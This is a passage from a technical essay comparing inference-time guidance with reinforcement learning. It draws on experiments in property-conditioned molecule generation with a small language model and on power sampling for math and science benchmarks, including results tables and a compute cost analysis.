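Training with a "good" label fixes the goal at training time. Peysakhovich and Berman avoid this limit by training on descriptions instead, teaching Qwen3-0.6B to write molecules as strings of text given any selection from 25 properties, such as weight and solubility in fat. When a user supplies a new reward, their method uses it to score a sample of property descriptions from real molecules. At every token, the method compares the model's prediction under each description with its prediction without one, then shifts the probabilities towards the high-scoring descriptions and away from the low-scoring ones. Each description requires a separate run of the model.

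They tested 24 reward functions of the kind a chemist might use. In the table, 0 is the base model's average reward and 1 is the reward for the best combination of properties they could find by inspection.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance with 8 descriptions | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance with 64 descriptions | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| RL, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| RL, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
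| RL, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Asking for the best combination directly | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Guidance with 64 descriptions did about as well as 1,000 steps of RL. A few rewards raise the mean for 2,000 steps a lot, because RL scored far above 1 on them by generating molecules unlike any in the training data. Asking for the best combination of properties worked well when real molecules had that combination, but it scored −0.14 on one reward because the properties rarely occur together.

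The RL run used 84 molecules per step, so 1,000 steps took about 336,000 units of compute, counting 4 for each molecule because software does the scoring. Guidance adds 64 units per molecule, so RL uses less compute overall only after about 5,000 molecules. Peysakhovich and Berman also tried 16 training settings for each reward, and including those raises the threshold to 84,000. A chemist who revises the goal every week might never generate that many molecules for one goal. The result may not carry over to text. Peysakhovich and Berman chose molecules partly because the usual preference datasets for language models contain few real conflicts between attributes.

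The guided model can also speed up RL. Peysakhovich and Berman trained the base model for 50 steps to imitate the guided model, then switched to ordinary RL. The resulting model improved much faster than one trained by RL alone. Repeating the imitation later in training was unstable, probably because the labelled model no longer matched the RL model's output.

### Whether they are rivals

BOND and power self-distillation show that the same target distribution can come from selecting among samples or from training, and that the training can include an RL update. Choosing between steering and RL is therefore mostly a decision about whether to use computation at generation time or in training, which depends on the number of queries, how often the goal changes and who has the weights.

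That doesn't hold for every task. When tools or other people affect the outcome, as in the database and forum example, a distilled model can't reproduce the luck behind the winning episodes, so training needs a different target from the one used for selection.

The gains also overlap when developers use both methods. Ji and colleagues tested their power sampler on DeepSeek-Math-7B before and after GRPO training on mathematics. On MATH500, the sampler raised accuracy from 36.2% to 46.4% before GRPO but only from 49.2% to 50.2% after it, as one would expect if RL had already produced most of the same sharpening. On GPQA's science questions, where GRPO had made no difference, power sampling raised both models' accuracy from 33.3% to 36.4%.
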